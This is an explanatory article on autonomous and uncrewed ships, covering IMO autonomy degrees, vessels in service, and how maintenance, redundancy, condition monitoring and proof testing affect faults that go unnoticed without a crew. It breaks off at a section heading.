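# Autonomous ships left unattended: how neglected maintenance and weak supervision let faults and drift go unnoticed

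## What autonomous ships are and who looks after them

An autonomous ship can operate, to varying degrees, without human interaction. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency that regulates shipping, calls such a vessel a Maritime Autonomous Surface Ship, or MASS. The term covers both a passenger ferry whose crew lets software steer between two ports and a 24-metre inspection vessel that sails with nobody aboard.

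All autonomous ships need upkeep. Salt, heat and vibration wear down machinery, dirt settles on sensors, and software meets conditions that its developers never tested. On a conventional ship, the crew notices much of this during ordinary work, often without looking for it. An autonomous ship has fewer people aboard, or has its crew ashore, so it depends more on the inspections, tests, watches and reviews that its owner has planned. When one of these is skipped or done only on paper, the ship has an oversight lapse. Conventional ships have such lapses too, but someone aboard may still notice the resulting problem by chance.

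### The four degrees of autonomy

IMO sorted autonomous ships into four degrees of autonomy for a review of its treaties, and lists them in *Autonomous shipping*. Crossley (2026), in *Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS)*, reminded shipowners that the scale is not mandatory and that it does not cover an ordinary ship with a full crew and modern alarms.

**Degree one** is a ship with automated processes and decision support. Seafarers aboard operate it and are ready to take control of any process that runs unsupervised. One example is the Japanese ferry *Olympia Dream Seto*. Its software adjusts course, steering and propulsion, while an experienced crew stays aboard and can override it manually, according to The Nippon Foundation's *World’s First Fully Autonomous Passenger Ferry to Start Commercial Service in Japan*.

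**Degree two** is a ship that people control from another location, with seafarers aboard who can step in. The electric cargo vessel *Marit*, which crosses the Oslofjord for the Norwegian grocer ASKO, partly fits this description. Its chief engineer works ashore, but two people were still aboard in mid-2026, according to *This technology makes it possible to be a seafarer—on land* from the Norwegian research institute SINTEF.

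**Degree three** is the same arrangement with nobody aboard. The 24-metre inspection vessel *Reach Remote 1* works this way. Its owner, Reach Subsea (2026), announced in February that Norway's maritime authority had replaced the vessel's temporary permission with a full trading certificate. The Maritime and Coastguard Agency's *UK–Norway collaboration enables vital offshore energy operations* (2026) describes the vessel's work in British waters.

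**Degree four** is a fully autonomous ship, whose operating system makes decisions and determines actions by itself. No such ship seems to exist. Legal 500's *Autonomous Ships, Emerging Risks* (2026) says outright that there are none. A law article is weak evidence for this, but nothing in the shipping sources contradicts it.

Real ships don't fit the scale neatly. BIMCO, a shipowners' association, treats automation, remote control and manning as three separate dimensions, and a ship can score high on one and low on another. A ship with no crew aboard doesn't have to be highly autonomous, but *Defining Ship Autonomy by Characteristic Factors* notes that it needs some autonomy to fall back on because the link to shore can fail.

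### What is in service

Japan has approved four coastal ships for autonomous navigation: a ferry, two container ships and a vehicle carrier. The largest, the 173.8-metre *Hokuren Maru No. 2*, carries raw milk and other farm produce on a round trip of about 1,600 kilometres between Kushiro and Hitachi. The container ship *Genbu*, 134.9 metres long, has run between Kobe and Tokyo since January 2026. The Nippon Foundation's *Japanese Consortia Start Commercial Service of Two Fully Autonomous Ships* (2026) gives these figures. It also uses the word "crewless" loosely, since a photograph in the foundation's *Autonomous Seas* (2026) shows a crew member on *Genbu*'s bridge at night, watching the navigation screens.

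The foundation also describes the ships as "Level 4", which is easily confused with IMO's degree four. The level comes from the scale for self-driving cars. In The Nippon Foundation's *World’s 1st Simultaneous Monitoring and Support for Multiple Autonomous Vessels* (2026), it means navigation without human intervention in a designated area and under certain conditions. Engineers call such limits the operational envelope, the conditions and capabilities within which the ship has been shown to operate safely.

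Norway's best-known autonomous ship is *Yara Birkeland*, which runs on batteries and can carry 120 standard containers. Yara, its owner, says it carries fertiliser from a factory in Porsgrunn to the port of Brevik. It has sailed under human supervision since 2022, according to Kasimatis in *What IMO’s MASS Code means for remote control and autonomy at sea*.

These are all short-range ships. Work on autonomous ocean crossings so far consists mostly of studies and plans. In June 2026 the Korean firm Avikus and its partners began studying whether a ship's bridge could be left empty in open water with light traffic, using a 325,000-tonne ore carrier as the test case. The Maritime Executive's *Polaris Evaluates "Unmanned Bridge" for Open-Ocean Navigation* reports that the partners will consider crew response times when they set the limits, so this ship too would have a crew aboard. IMO adopted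 a voluntary safety code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026. Its announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), acknowledged that there are still few crewless and remotely operated ships.

Small craft are much further along. An uncrewed surface vessel (USV) has nobody aboard and is controlled remotely, by its own software, or by both. Most USVs survey the seabed, inspect pipelines or collect ocean data. MarineLink's *Autonomy Offshore* attributes the difference in pace partly to law: most USVs stay in one country's waters and are subject to national rules, while large ships on international voyages need international ones. *Reach Remote 1* is among the largest of these small craft. Navies are building larger uncrewed prototypes, including the American *Defiant*, whose design makes no provision for people aboard.

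A USV's record is limited evidence of how a merchant ship would perform. The USV is small, returns to port often, and can stay there in bad weather. A large cargo ship carries far more machinery, and a breakdown can leave it adrift in a shipping lane.

### Who looks after a conventional ship

A conventional cargo ship gets attention in layers, each on its own clock.

An officer keeps watch on the bridge day and night while the ship is under way, and checks the radar, the chart and the satellite position against one another and against the view from the window.

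Engineers make rounds of the machinery every few hours. They read the gauges mounted on the machines, listen, put a hand on a pump casing and look under the floor plates for oil. Much of what they notice is not measured by any sensor.

Planned maintenance runs over weeks and months. A schedule sets jobs, such as changing filters, opening pumps and testing alarms, by date or by running hours. The crew does much of the work at sea with spares from the ship's store.

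Classification societies set technical standards for ships and send surveyors to inspect the hull, machinery and safety equipment. These class surveys take place every year, with a far more thorough one every five years.

A superintendent in the owner's office ashore reads the ship's reports, orders parts, books the dry dock and asks why a job is overdue.

The layers overlap, so one can catch a fault that another missed. An engineer who opens a pump for scheduled maintenance may find a worn bearing that went unnoticed during a month of rounds.

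### The engine room that empties at night

On many merchant ships, nobody is in the engine room for a few hours at night. Under the rules, this is a periodically unattended machinery space, and shipowners have used the arrangement since the 1960s.

On a typical night, the duty engineer makes a last round, sets the standby pumps to start automatically and switches the alarms through to the cabins. Controllers then hold temperatures and pressures steady. If the lubricating oil pressure falls, a standby pump starts. If the pressure keeps falling, an alarm sounds in the duty engineer's cabin and on the bridge, and if nobody responds within a few minutes, it alerts the other engineers. For the most dangerous faults, the safety system slows or stops the engine without waiting for a response.

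None of this makes the ship autonomous, but it explains why the engine department was an early candidate for moving ashore. Jarle Coll Blomhoff of DNV, the classification society that assessed the Norwegian scheme, called remote machinery support a natural first step because engineering functions aboard are already automated in many ways. His comment appeared in an announcement by Kongsberg Maritime, which supplies the technology.

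He is right about monitoring, but repair is different. The empty engine room works because an engineer with tools is a few minutes' walk away and the whole engine team comes back in the morning. A ship without a crew still has the controllers and alarms, but it has no engineer nearby and no team coming back.

### What changes when the crew leaves

The **bridge watch** passes partly to software and partly to a remote operations centre, where people ashore monitor or control one or more ships. Cameras and radar replace the view from the bridge, and the watch depends on a data link that also needs maintenance. Kongsberg reports that seagulls nested on the satellite antennas of *Reach Remote 1* and occasionally disrupted its connection. On a crewed ship, a deckhand would clear the nests.

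Engineers can easily do the screen-watching part of their rounds from shore. SINTEF reports that one chief engineer in a remote operations centre now oversees three ships, which Kongsberg Maritime had earlier named as *Yara Birkeland*, *Marit* and *Marit*'s sister ship *Therese*. The engineer can monitor and control the power system, ballast water and deck machinery from a desk, but can't walk around the ship, listen to the machinery or touch it. Sensors can replace those checks only where a designer foresaw the need, and a slowly leaking pipe joint or a loose bracket may produce no signal.

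During normal operation, the shore crew sees only the most critical information from each ship, according to SINTEF. When a ship runs into difficulty, the crew gets an alert and the screens switch to a full view. If several ships have trouble at once, another crew takes over some of them. This arrangement lets a few people monitor several ships, but a fault that raises no alert may get no attention.

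**Planned maintenance** is concentrated in port. Nobody can change a filter at sea, so the ship needs parts that last until the next port call or duplicates that can take over. Short routes make this manageable, and *Yara Birkeland* is never far from a quay where a technician can board. Small USVs have a similar arrangement when a supplier sells survey data as a service, because the supplier owns, maintains, launches and recovers the craft. According to MarineLink's survey of the market, mission planning, maintenance and the handling of exceptions still rely heavily on people.

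**Class surveys** continue and cover more than before. Kasimatis, writing for DNV, explains that an owner must also document, verify and have certified the remote operations centre. Surveyors lose a source of information, because there is no resident engineer to tell them about problems such as a generator that has been hard to start for months.

The **owner's office** takes on most of the work and may share it with other firms. Massterly, a joint venture of Kongsberg Maritime and the shipping group Wilhelmsen, runs the centre in Horten that serves the three Norwegian ships. Yara and ASKO are its customers. A worn part can then involve an owner, a centre operator and an equipment maker. Kasimatis lists the division of responsibility between ship, master and centre as one of the open questions.

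### How things go wrong

The failure rate, written λ, is the expected number of failures per unit of operating time. Suppose that twenty ships each run one cooling pump for 5,000 hours a year, and that two of the pumps fail. That is two failures in 100,000 hours:

λ = 2 / 100,000 = 0.00002 per hour, or one failure per 50,000 hours.

A pump that fails on average once every 50,000 hours sounds reliable, but a ship with a hundred equally reliable parts, all running continuously, should expect a failure about every 500 hours, or three weeks. A crew aboard can fix most of these failures in a morning.

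A hidden failure is a fault with no visible effect until the failed item is needed. For example, a float switch should sound an alarm when water collects in the bottom of the engine room. If rust jams the switch, the alarm panel stays quiet, just as it would on a dry ship with a working switch. The fault has an effect only when water comes in and no alarm sounds.

Drift is a gradual change in a system's behaviour, or in the world it works in, that takes it away from what was tested and approved. A ship that berths itself relies on figures for how fast its hull slows down and turns. Weed and barnacles growing on the hull change how it moves a little every week, so the figures become less accurate even though no part has broken and the software has not changed since it was approved.

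These faults leave different traces. When a fuel pipe bursts, pressure drops and alarms sound within seconds. A bearing wears slowly, running hotter and shaking more as the months pass, so anyone who compares this month's readings with last year's can spot the wear before the bearing fails.

A change is hard to notice when it leaves every indicator normal. Suppose a sensor in the engine's cooling water has come to read five degrees low. The controller holds the reading at 80 degrees, so the water is actually at 85. The screens on the ship and in the remote operations centre both show 80. Watching them more closely, or keeping a longer record of the same readings, would not reveal the error. That takes a second, independent check, such as a thermometer on the pipe or an engineer who notices that the casing is hotter than it used to be. Crewed ships get many such checks simply because people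 are on board.

### Evidence on long unattended running

Direct evidence comes from small craft and covers short periods. The USV *PIONEER* spent just over 100 hours off Plymouth in June 2026 without physical intervention, according to MarineLink's *ACUA Ocean USV Collects 100 Hours of Continuous Multi-Domain Data* (2026). Laursen (2026), in *Surveys, Offshore Energy Inspections Leverage Autonomous Technology*, gives the DriX O-16 survey craft an endurance of up to 30 days, though this figure is a capability rather than a record of an actual voyage. *Reach Remote 1* may prove more informative, since most of its capacity was booked from April to September 2026, according to Marine Technology News' *Reach Subsea Secures Equinor Contracts for Uncrewed Vessel Operations* (2026).

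Larger ships have longer records, but they sailed with people aboard. *Yara Birkeland*'s years of service show that the automation can do useful work under supervision, but they show much less about what would have happened with nobody there. The same is true of the first tests on *Hokuren Maru No. 2*. *Japan Certifies Its First RoRo with Autonomous Navigation* (The Maritime Executive, 2026) reports that the ship's navigation system reached an average operational rate of 96 percent in those tests. If the other 4 percent was time out of action, it would come to nearly an hour a day on a ship that never stopped, which a crew can cover.

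All other evidence is indirect. Accident reports show what happened on crewed ships when people left the automation alone. Maintenance records give failure rates, but only for machines that engineers were tending, and they don't count a bearing replaced before it fails as a failure. Models can extrapolate those rates to longer periods if their assumptions hold. Other industries have run unattended equipment for longer, though seldom in salt water. Little research has focused on the remote operations centre itself. *Towards Efficient Certification of Maritime Remote Operation Centers* (Neurohr, Saager and colleagues, 2025) cites a review of risk models for automated ships in which only two studies explicitly dealt with communication between ship and centre.

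No large merchant ship is known to have run for years without people aboard, so nobody has a log of every fault on such a ship, showing when it began and when somebody noticed it. Such a log would settle most of these questions.

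## How long machinery runs without repair

Nobody has left a large merchant ship's engine room unattended until it stopped, so estimates of how long one would run start from records of crewed engine rooms. Engineers fit a curve to the times between past faults and use it to estimate the chance that a machine will reach a given age without a fault. The result depends on what they count as a fault and whether anyone can make repairs during that time.

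### The survival curve

A constant failure rate λ describes a machine that never ages: it is as likely to fail in its first hour as in its ten-thousandth. Many machines do age, and engineers usually allow for this with the Weibull distribution, a family of curves with two adjustable numbers. It gives the probability S(t) that a machine is still running at time t:

S(t) = exp[−(t/β)^α]

The scale β stretches or shrinks the curve in time. Whatever the value of α, a fraction exp(−1), or about 37 percent, of the machines survive to t = β. The shape α describes how the failure rate changes with age. If α is 1, the rate is constant and equals 1/β. If α is above 1, the rate rises, as it does for a bearing that wears. If α is below 1, the rate falls, which is typical of new equipment whose assembly faults show up early.

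If two kinds of pump both have a β of 1,000 hours, but one has an α of 1 and the other an α of 3, then 61 percent of the first kind reach 500 hours and 22 percent reach 1,500. Of the second kind, 88 percent reach 500 hours but only 3 percent reach 1,500. Replacing the pumps every 500 hours would prevent most failures where α is 3. It would not help where α is 1, because the failure rate is constant and a new pump is as likely to fail in the next hour as the one it replaced.

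Fitting new parts before departure is one of the few precautions an owner can take for a ship with nobody aboard, but it only prevents failures that come with age. Eriksen's 2021 doctoral thesis at the University of Southern Denmark, *Autonomous Ships from the Perspective of Operation and Maintenance*, cites a NASA maintenance guide in which 77 to 92 percent of failures occur at random, regardless of the part's age. The guide covers buildings and their equipment, so the range may not apply to ships. If it is roughly right for ships, new parts prevent only a minority of breakdowns.

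### An estimate from three ships

BahooToroody, Abaei and colleagues (2022), in *Prognostic health management of repairable ship systems through different autonomy degree*, fitted Weibull curves to the main engine of three roll-on/roll-off cargo ships, the kind that vehicles and trailers drive onto. The ships were 14 to 18 years old, worked in the Mediterranean and had the same machinery, built around four-stroke diesel engines. The data came from alarm records, maintenance records and engine logbooks. Interviews with the engine crew helped the researchers sort the entries into four kinds of event:

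- a **check**, in which someone inspects the main parts of the engine by eye or with a tool;
- **maintenance**, which the manufacturer prescribes in advance;
- a **replacement**, which is unplanned and follows abnormal performance;
- a **failure**, in which a broken engine part interrupts operation.

For each of IMO's four degrees of autonomy, they then worked out how long the engine would run before the first event the ship could not deal with. They assumed that people could replace parts only at degree one, carry out maintenance at degrees one and two, and make checks, remotely if necessary, at degrees one to three. At degree four, any of the four events ends the run.

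| Degree | What ends the run | Average run (weeks) | 95% interval for β (weeks) | Chance of 500 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | Failure | 236 | 0.4 to 1,142 | 99.9% |
| Two | Failure or replacement | 47 | 2.6 to 127 | 96% |
| Three | Failure, replacement or maintenance | 17 | 2.2 to 45 | 85% |
| Four | Failure, replacement, maintenance or check | 3 | 1.1 to 6.2 | 38% |

The three weeks in the bottom row is the time to the first event of any kind, which is usually a check rather than a breakdown. With a crew tending it, the same engine averages 236 weeks, or about four and a half years, between failures. Without a crew, an engine that misses its check in week three may well keep running for months.

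The data can't show how many months the machinery would run without repair. The engineers on these ships did make their checks, so the logbooks don't record what happens when nobody does. The intervals between checks also partly reflect the manufacturer's schedule and the crew's habits. If a more cautious chief engineer had ordered twice as many checks, the engine would have looked less fit to run alone.

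The last column of the table comes from putting the published averages of α and β into the survival formula. Five hundred hours is 2.98 weeks, so at degrees four and three:

S = exp[−(2.98/3.071)^1.019] = 0.38

S = exp[−(2.98/17.46)^1.025] = 0.85

(In one place the paper prints the formula with β multiplying t, but its average run times can be reproduced only by dividing t by β.) The 500 hours are a target from MUNIN, a research project that designed an uncrewed bulk carrier. *A probabilistic model to evaluate the resilience of unattended machinery plants* (Abaei, Hekkenberg and colleagues, 2022) adopted it as the minimum time such a ship's machinery must run by itself. By this estimate, the engine would need somebody's attention within 500 hours more often than not. An owner who wanted a 90 percent chance of completing a voyage without that attention would have to limit voyages to about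 two and a half days at degree four, two weeks at degree three and just under seven weeks at degree two.

All of these numbers are less certain than they look. The table gives 95 percent credible intervals, which have a 95 percent probability of containing the true β if the model is right. With α held at its average, moving β from one end of its interval to the other changes the 500-hour chance from 6 to 62 percent at degree four and from 25 to 94 percent at degree three. At degree one, where the data include few failures, the interval for β runs from three days to 22 years.

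The intervals for α are also too wide to confirm that the risk depends on time. BahooToroody and colleagues drew that conclusion because the average α is above 1 at every degree, but every interval includes 1. At degree two, the interval runs from 0.45 to 2.09, so the engine's need for new parts might be growing with age, holding steady or falling.

Two assumptions lower the estimates. The researchers assumed that the ship had no spare units that could take over and could not correct its own faults. They also ruled out unplanned replacements at degree two, although the seafarers aboard at that degree could presumably fit a part. A ship designed to run alone should do better than a converted one with an 18-year-old engine, but there is no comparable record to show how much better.

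### What a repair is worth

Designers usually compensate for unreliable parts with redundancy, meaning a second unit that can do the job when the first fails. How much this helps depends on whether anyone repairs the first unit.

Suppose two identical pumps run side by side, either can carry the whole load, and each fails on average once in 1,000 hours. With both running, the first failure comes after 500 hours on average. The surviving pump then lasts another 1,000 hours on average, so the pair lasts an average of 1,500 hours, only 50% longer than one pump alone.

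If an engineer aboard repairs a failed pump in 10 hours on average, the first failure still comes after 500 hours, but the other pump has to last only until the repair is done. The chance that it fails before then is about 1 in 101. On average, the pair therefore goes through 101 of these first failures, about 510 hours apart, before both pumps are down together. This takes 51,500 hours, or nearly six years.

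A ship with nobody aboard at sea falls between these cases, because a team in port can restore both pumps before each departure. Counting only time at sea, the same calculation gives:

| Repair arrangement | Average running time until both pumps are down |
|---|---|
| No repair | 1,500 hours |
| In port, every 14 days | about 4,000 hours |
| In port, every day | about 43,000 hours |
| At sea, in 10 hours on average | about 51,500 hours |

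A ship without a crew loses nearly all the benefit of a crew's repairs on an ocean crossing, but keeps most of it if it docks every day. This is a good reason, apart from any legal ones, for the first autonomous cargo ships to work on short routes.

### Faults that take out both units

The pumps in that example fail independently, but real pumps sometimes fail together. In a common-cause failure, one cause disables several supposedly independent items. Pumps in separate rooms may still use the same dirty fuel, run the same faulty software or have the same wrong seal, fitted by the same technician.

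Eriksen and Marie Lützen calculated how this affects redundancy. They took pump failure rates from OREDA, a database of equipment on offshore oil and gas installations, which recorded 524 critical failures in 8.67 million hours of operation, or about one per 16,500 hours. They assumed a ship that spends half the year at sea and cannot repair a pump until it reaches port.

A single pump on such a ship has a 23 percent chance of failing in a year. With a second pump on standby, the yearly chance of losing both is 0.02 percent if the ship makes one-day voyages and 0.26 percent if it makes fourteen-day voyages. A third pump lowers the fourteen-day figure to 0.0018 percent. On paper, an owner can reach almost any level of reliability by adding pumps.

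Eriksen and Lützen then assumed that 1 percent of failures hit all the pumps at once. The yearly risk on fourteen-day voyages rose to 0.53 percent with two pumps and 0.26 percent with three. Adding the third pump now only halved the risk, whereas before it had cut the risk more than a hundredfold. A fourth or fifth pump would barely reduce the risk further, because the common-cause failures alone account for the remaining 0.26 percent.

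The 1 percent is an assumption, since OREDA does not separate common-cause failures from the rest. Eriksen and Lützen mention another analyst's figure of up to 10 percent but could not tell where it came from. If it were right, the floor would be about 2.6 percent a year. The underlying failure rate is probably too low as well, because the database leaves out most failures at the beginning and end of a pump's life, along with failures of the motors and control units that drive it. The estimate also covers only one set of pumps. A main engine needs separate cooling, fuel and lubrication systems, and losing any of them stops the ship.

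In March 2019 the cruise ship *Viking Sky*, which had a full crew, lost propulsion and almost ran aground off Norway after three diesel generators, each apparently isolated from the others, lost lubricating oil pressure. Eriksen and Lützen, citing the Norwegian investigators' interim report, attribute the failure to a combination of poor operating practice and rough weather. Redundancy didn't prevent the loss of propulsion because both affected all three generators.

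Abaei and colleagues regard redundancy as an effective way to make an unattended engine room resilient. Eriksen agrees that uncrewed ships need more of it but thinks it won't be enough, and adds that every extra unit brings more valves, controls and connections, which can create new ways for things to fail together. The pump figures suggest that adding a second pump helps a great deal, even with common-cause failures included, but that beyond two the money is better spent on finding what could make the pumps fail together.

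Having a crew aboard doesn't guarantee a quick repair either. The destroyer USS *Benfold*, with about 300 sailors aboard, lost power for four days in the Pacific in July 2026 after a generator breakdown and was towed to port, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Navy destroyer with 300 sailors aboard broke down for four days* (2026). The Navy named no cause, so the case can't be counted as a common-cause failure. It does show that the 10-hour repair in the example above is an average for ordinary faults, and that no crew can repair some faults.

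### What can wait for port

Most preventive work, the jobs on the planned maintenance schedule, doesn't have to happen at sea. Eriksen, Lützen and Ingrid Utne went through the cooling water system of a main engine part by part and listed the preventive jobs it would need with and without a crew. The lists were nearly the same, and port calls left enough time for the jobs. The difference was in corrective work, the repair of something that has already failed, which at sea requires someone on board to do it. For every item they analysed, the uncrewed ship needed extra redundancy to bring the risk down to an acceptable level, and its risk did not fall below that of the crewed ship in any scenario.

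One cooling system is only a small part of a ship. Maintenance on five gas tankers averaged 14,311 working hours per ship per year, according to records of 26,433 jobs. That is more than eight full-time positions. The tankers spent 14 percent of their time in port, and Eriksen calculated that 10.8 people would have to work around the clock during that time to do all the maintenance there.

He considers a team of that size realistic, but only as a bare minimum. It is enough only if the team works at every port of call and uses every hour of the stay. Many tanker terminals are in remote places where such a team would be hard to maintain, and the length of a port call is often uncertain. An engineer at sea who finds an unexpected crack while overhauling a pump can spend another day on the job, but a port team has to finish before the ship sails, delay the ship or leave the work for a later port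 call.

Taking the crew off doesn't reduce the maintenance workload much. Having no cabins, galley or lifeboats to look after cuts the hours by 18 percent, but the duplicate machinery that the ship now needs adds 14 percent, leaving a net reduction of 4 percent. If the owner keeps some accommodation so that a repair team can travel with the ship when necessary, the total rises by 4 percent instead.

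On a small car ferry that Eriksen studied, maintenance took up 7 percent of the crew's working time. On two cargo ships and a large ferry, it took up around half, excluding catering and hotel work. The small ferry also lay in port every night. Autonomous ships now in service fit this pattern, so their good results are weak evidence of how a tanker would perform.

### Thirty days on a test stand

The US Navy has tested whether engines can run unattended for long periods. A 2021 law passed by Congress required the Navy to run engine systems for 720 hours, or 30 days, before it began developing large uncrewed vessels. No one could touch the equipment during the test, even for repairs or routine maintenance. Six systems passed between December 2023 and September 2024, according to NAVSEA's *U.S. Navy Completes Final Testing Milestone for Unmanned Surface Vessel Program* (2024). They included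 large diesels from Caterpillar, Cummins and MTU, some tested with a generator or with their fuel and oil systems. Wilson (2024), in *Navy completes congressionally mandated USV engine testing on six systems*, explains that an engine system must pass before the Navy can use it on a large uncrewed vessel.

The Navy concluded that the engines were mature enough to power a ship for 30 days without maintenance. A single pass is weaker evidence than that. If the failure rate λ is constant, the chance of getting through 720 hours without a failure is exp(−720λ). To find the worst engine that could plausibly have passed, set this chance at 5 percent:

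exp(−720λ) = 0.05, so λ = 3.0 / 720 = 1 / 240 per hour

An engine that breaks down every 240 hours on average has a one in twenty chance of passing the 30-day test, so one pass rules out, with 95 percent confidence, only engines that break down more often than that. To show with the same confidence that an engine has a 90 percent chance of completing a 30-day mission, the Navy would need 29 passes in a row. The six systems tested were different models, so their results can't be pooled. If they had been the same model, their combined 4,320 hours would have ruled out an average of more than one failure per 1,440 hours.

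Long service records suggest that commercial marine diesels break down much less often than every ten days. But those records come from engines with people looking after them, and the test was meant to run without that care.

Conditions were also easier than at sea. The sixth test took place at a truck company's site in Tooele, Utah, far from salt air and with no waves to tilt the oil in the sump. The 30-day test ran from June 19 to September 5, a span of 78 days, and NAVSEA does not explain the difference. The extra time may have been for preparation, but if it included a failed attempt, the pass would be weaker evidence of reliability.

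### *Defiant*'s year at sea

DARPA, the US military's research agency, developed the uncrewed prototype *Defiant* in an attempt to build a ship that needs no repair at sea. *Defiant* is a 55-metre, 240-tonne vessel.

The designers of the NOMARS ship expected parts to fail and planned for the ship to keep running without them, an approach they call graceful degradation. According to DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022), the target is for the ship to still meet its full requirements at 15 knots or more after a year at sea, with some equipment dead. To make this possible, the designers spread power generation over several units, backed it with large batteries and put the propulsion in pods. The main components are modules that an ordinary yacht yard can swap between missions.

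In effect, the design omits the repairs at sea that gave the pair of pumps its 51,500 hours, and instead aims to start with enough spare units to last until the next overhaul. Whether this works depends on common-cause failures, which spares do not prevent.

So far the ship has not come close to a year. According to DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log of the trials, the extended demonstration began in September 2025 with a five-day passage of more than 1,100 nautical miles from Washington State to California. *Defiant* then spent a week in tests, during which it reached nearly 20 knots and took on water through a refuelling hose with nobody aboard. It covered another 1,000 nautical miles and put in at Long Beach at the end of the month. Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve its reliability. It was back on the water in February 2026, and in late March it was in acceptance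 trials for new navigation and machinery control software.

Since then the news has been about new equipment. In May the generator maker Hyliion announced a 2027 trial of its low-maintenance power units aboard *Defiant* (Daigle, 2026, *USX-1 Defiant USV chosen as platform for KARNO power-gen sea trial*). In November the boatbuilder Arc said that it would supply the ship's power management and electrical systems, which are designed to isolate faults and recover from them without help. According to Arc's announcement, published in Seapower Magazine as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), *Defiant* can stay at sea for up to 90 days. DARPA originally planned a three-month demonstration, so this figure may just be the length of the next trial. Ninety days is a quarter of the design aim and eighteen times the longest passage for which DARPA has published a duration.

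A much smaller craft has run for longer than *Defiant*'s five-day passage. In May 2026 the company MARTAC announced that its T38 Devil Ray had spent eight days (192 hours) off California without intervention or an escort, according to Navy Leaders' *MARTAC Hails Success Of Eight-Day Devil Ray USV Mission* (2026). Shephard Media's *SOF Week 2026* (2026) calls this a record. For two of those days the boat ran by design on one of its two engines and held its position without trouble. This was an easy, small-scale case of graceful degradation, because the idle engine was healthy and no system had to detect a fault or select what to shut down.

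### Watching machinery from shore

With no engineer making rounds, a port team has to rely on condition monitoring to learn what needs fixing. Sensors record each machine's temperatures, pressures, vibration and oil condition. Software compares the readings with those of a healthy machine under the same load, because an engine runs hotter at full power than at half power. If the difference keeps growing, someone ashore estimates how long the part will last and orders a replacement for the next port call.

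Sensor monitoring is in some ways better than an engineer's inspection round. A sensor can take a reading every second, and a computer can detect a rise in vibration over six months that an engineer would not feel by hand. It also saves work on a crewed ship, because engineers can leave a healthy pump closed instead of opening it on a fixed schedule.

Condition monitoring works only if a fault produces something measurable, and does so early enough for someone to act. Eriksen takes these two requirements from the maintenance engineer John Moubray. The second is much harder to meet with nobody aboard. A bearing that gives five days' warning is no problem for a crew with a spare in the store, or for a ferry that docks tonight. On a fourteen-day crossing, the shore staff may learn from the same warning only that the ship is going to stop. They can slow the engine or switch to a standby unit,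 if there is one and it starts, which only a proof test (a deliberate trial run) can show.

Some faults are too small for the automation to react to. In the cooling system that Eriksen and his colleagues studied, a standby pump starts when the pressure drops. A burst seal drops the pressure at once, so the standby pump takes over with little or no interruption, but a slow leak may never lower the pressure enough to start it. The water drains away over hours or days until too little is left to cool the engine, which then shuts down even though both pumps still work. An engineer on a round would see the puddle, and a level sensor in the tank would also catch the leak.

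Much condition monitoring also needs people. Engineers point thermal cameras at switchboards, measure the resistance of motor windings with handheld meters and partly dismantle machines to look inside. Eriksen points out that a crewed ship can use every monitoring method an uncrewed ship can, plus some that an uncrewed ship cannot. An uncrewed ship therefore has fewer ways to monitor its machinery, even though it needs monitoring more. It can carry extra sensors, but those also fail, and somebody has to check them in port.

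Near-misses, incidents that could have become accidents but didn't, provide the best available measure of what people notice. Eriksen selected 481 incidents with the potential for a serious accident from 7,205 reports from crewed ships: fires, flooding, and contact with other ships or objects. People discovered 87 percent of them by being there, and alarms and instruments found the rest.

That share probably overstates the case for a crew. People write the reports, and they may not think a problem worth reporting if an alarm sounded and the automation dealt with it. These ships also had sensors suited to a crewed ship, and a designer would fit more on an uncrewed one. But the crews also dealt with the problems they found. Eriksen judged that almost all the fires and floods would have been harder to stop on an uncrewed ship. About half could have been contained remotely, but not repaired.

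## Protective devices that fail without anyone knowing

Alarms, trips and standby units have to discover most fires and floods if people no longer do. A trip shuts down a machine or disconnects a circuit when a measurement passes a set limit. Most faults in these devices are hidden failures. For example, if the trip that should stop an overspeeding engine fails, the engine runs normally until it overspeeds and the trip doesn't stop it.

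A ship may never need some of its protective devices. *Average probability of a dangerous failure on demand* (Brissaud and Oliveira, 2015) puts the usual frequency of real demands on an industrial safety function at between once in 10 years and once in 10,000 years. A ship could go to the scrapyard with a trip that never worked. Its alarm log would be as empty as that of a ship whose working trip was never needed. To tell the two apart, somebody has to do a proof test, which makes the device act.

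### The chance that a device is dead

Suppose a device works at the time of a test, and let λ be the rate of its hidden failures only. If the rate is constant, the chance that the device is dead t years later is

F(t) = 1 − e^(−λt)

This chance is zero just after a good test and climbs until the next one. An emergency can come at any moment in between, so engineers take the average over the test interval T. They call it the average probability of failure on demand, or PFD:

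PFD = (1/T) ∫₀ᵀ (1 − e^(−λt)) dt = 1 − (1 − e^(−λT)) / (λT)

When λT is small, e^(−λT) is very nearly 1 − λT + (λT)²/2, and substituting that leaves

PFD ≈ λT/2

The approximation also makes sense without the calculus. The chance that the device fails during the interval is about λT. If it does fail, it fails halfway through on average and stays dead for the remaining half.

Take a device with λ = 0.02 per year, or one hidden failure in 50 years:

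| Time between tests | Average chance of being dead | Chance at the end of the interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5 years | 4.8% | 9.5% |
| 7 years | 6.7% | 13.1% |

The approximation gives 1 percent for yearly tests and 5 percent for tests every five years, which is close enough for most purposes. The rate works out at 2.3 failures per million hours, which is realistic for industrial equipment. Lundteigen (2026), in *Reliability and Safety Analysis*, gives about one per million hours as typical and uses three per million for a valve in a worked example.

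A ship has many such devices. If it has fifty, each with a 13 percent chance of having failed after seven years without testing, six or seven will probably have failed, and the chance that all fifty work is less than one in a thousand.

The risk also depends on how often the ship needs the device. If the ship needs it in an emergency once in ten years, and the device is not working 5 percent of the time, the ship will face an emergency unprotected about once in 200 years. An owner with a hundred such ships should expect this about once every two years.

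Fitting a second device helps, except against common-cause failures, which can disable both. If either device alone can do the job and both are tested on the same day, the average chance that both have failed is about (λT)²/3, where λ is each device's failure rate and T is the time between tests. With tests every five years, that is 0.33 percent. *Calculation of system reliability metrics*, a set of Norwegian lecture notes, shows that testing the devices half an interval apart cuts this by 38 percent, to 0.21 percent, with no extra tests, because they no longer reach their least reliable point at the same time.

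All these figures assume that the device worked when it was installed. A trip with crossed wires has never worked, and manufacturers' failure rates don't cover that. Lundteigen expects such faults in design, installation and maintenance to contribute more to real failure rates than random breakdowns do. The formula is therefore likely to give an optimistic result if the owner uses failure rates from a catalogue.

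### Tests that miss faults

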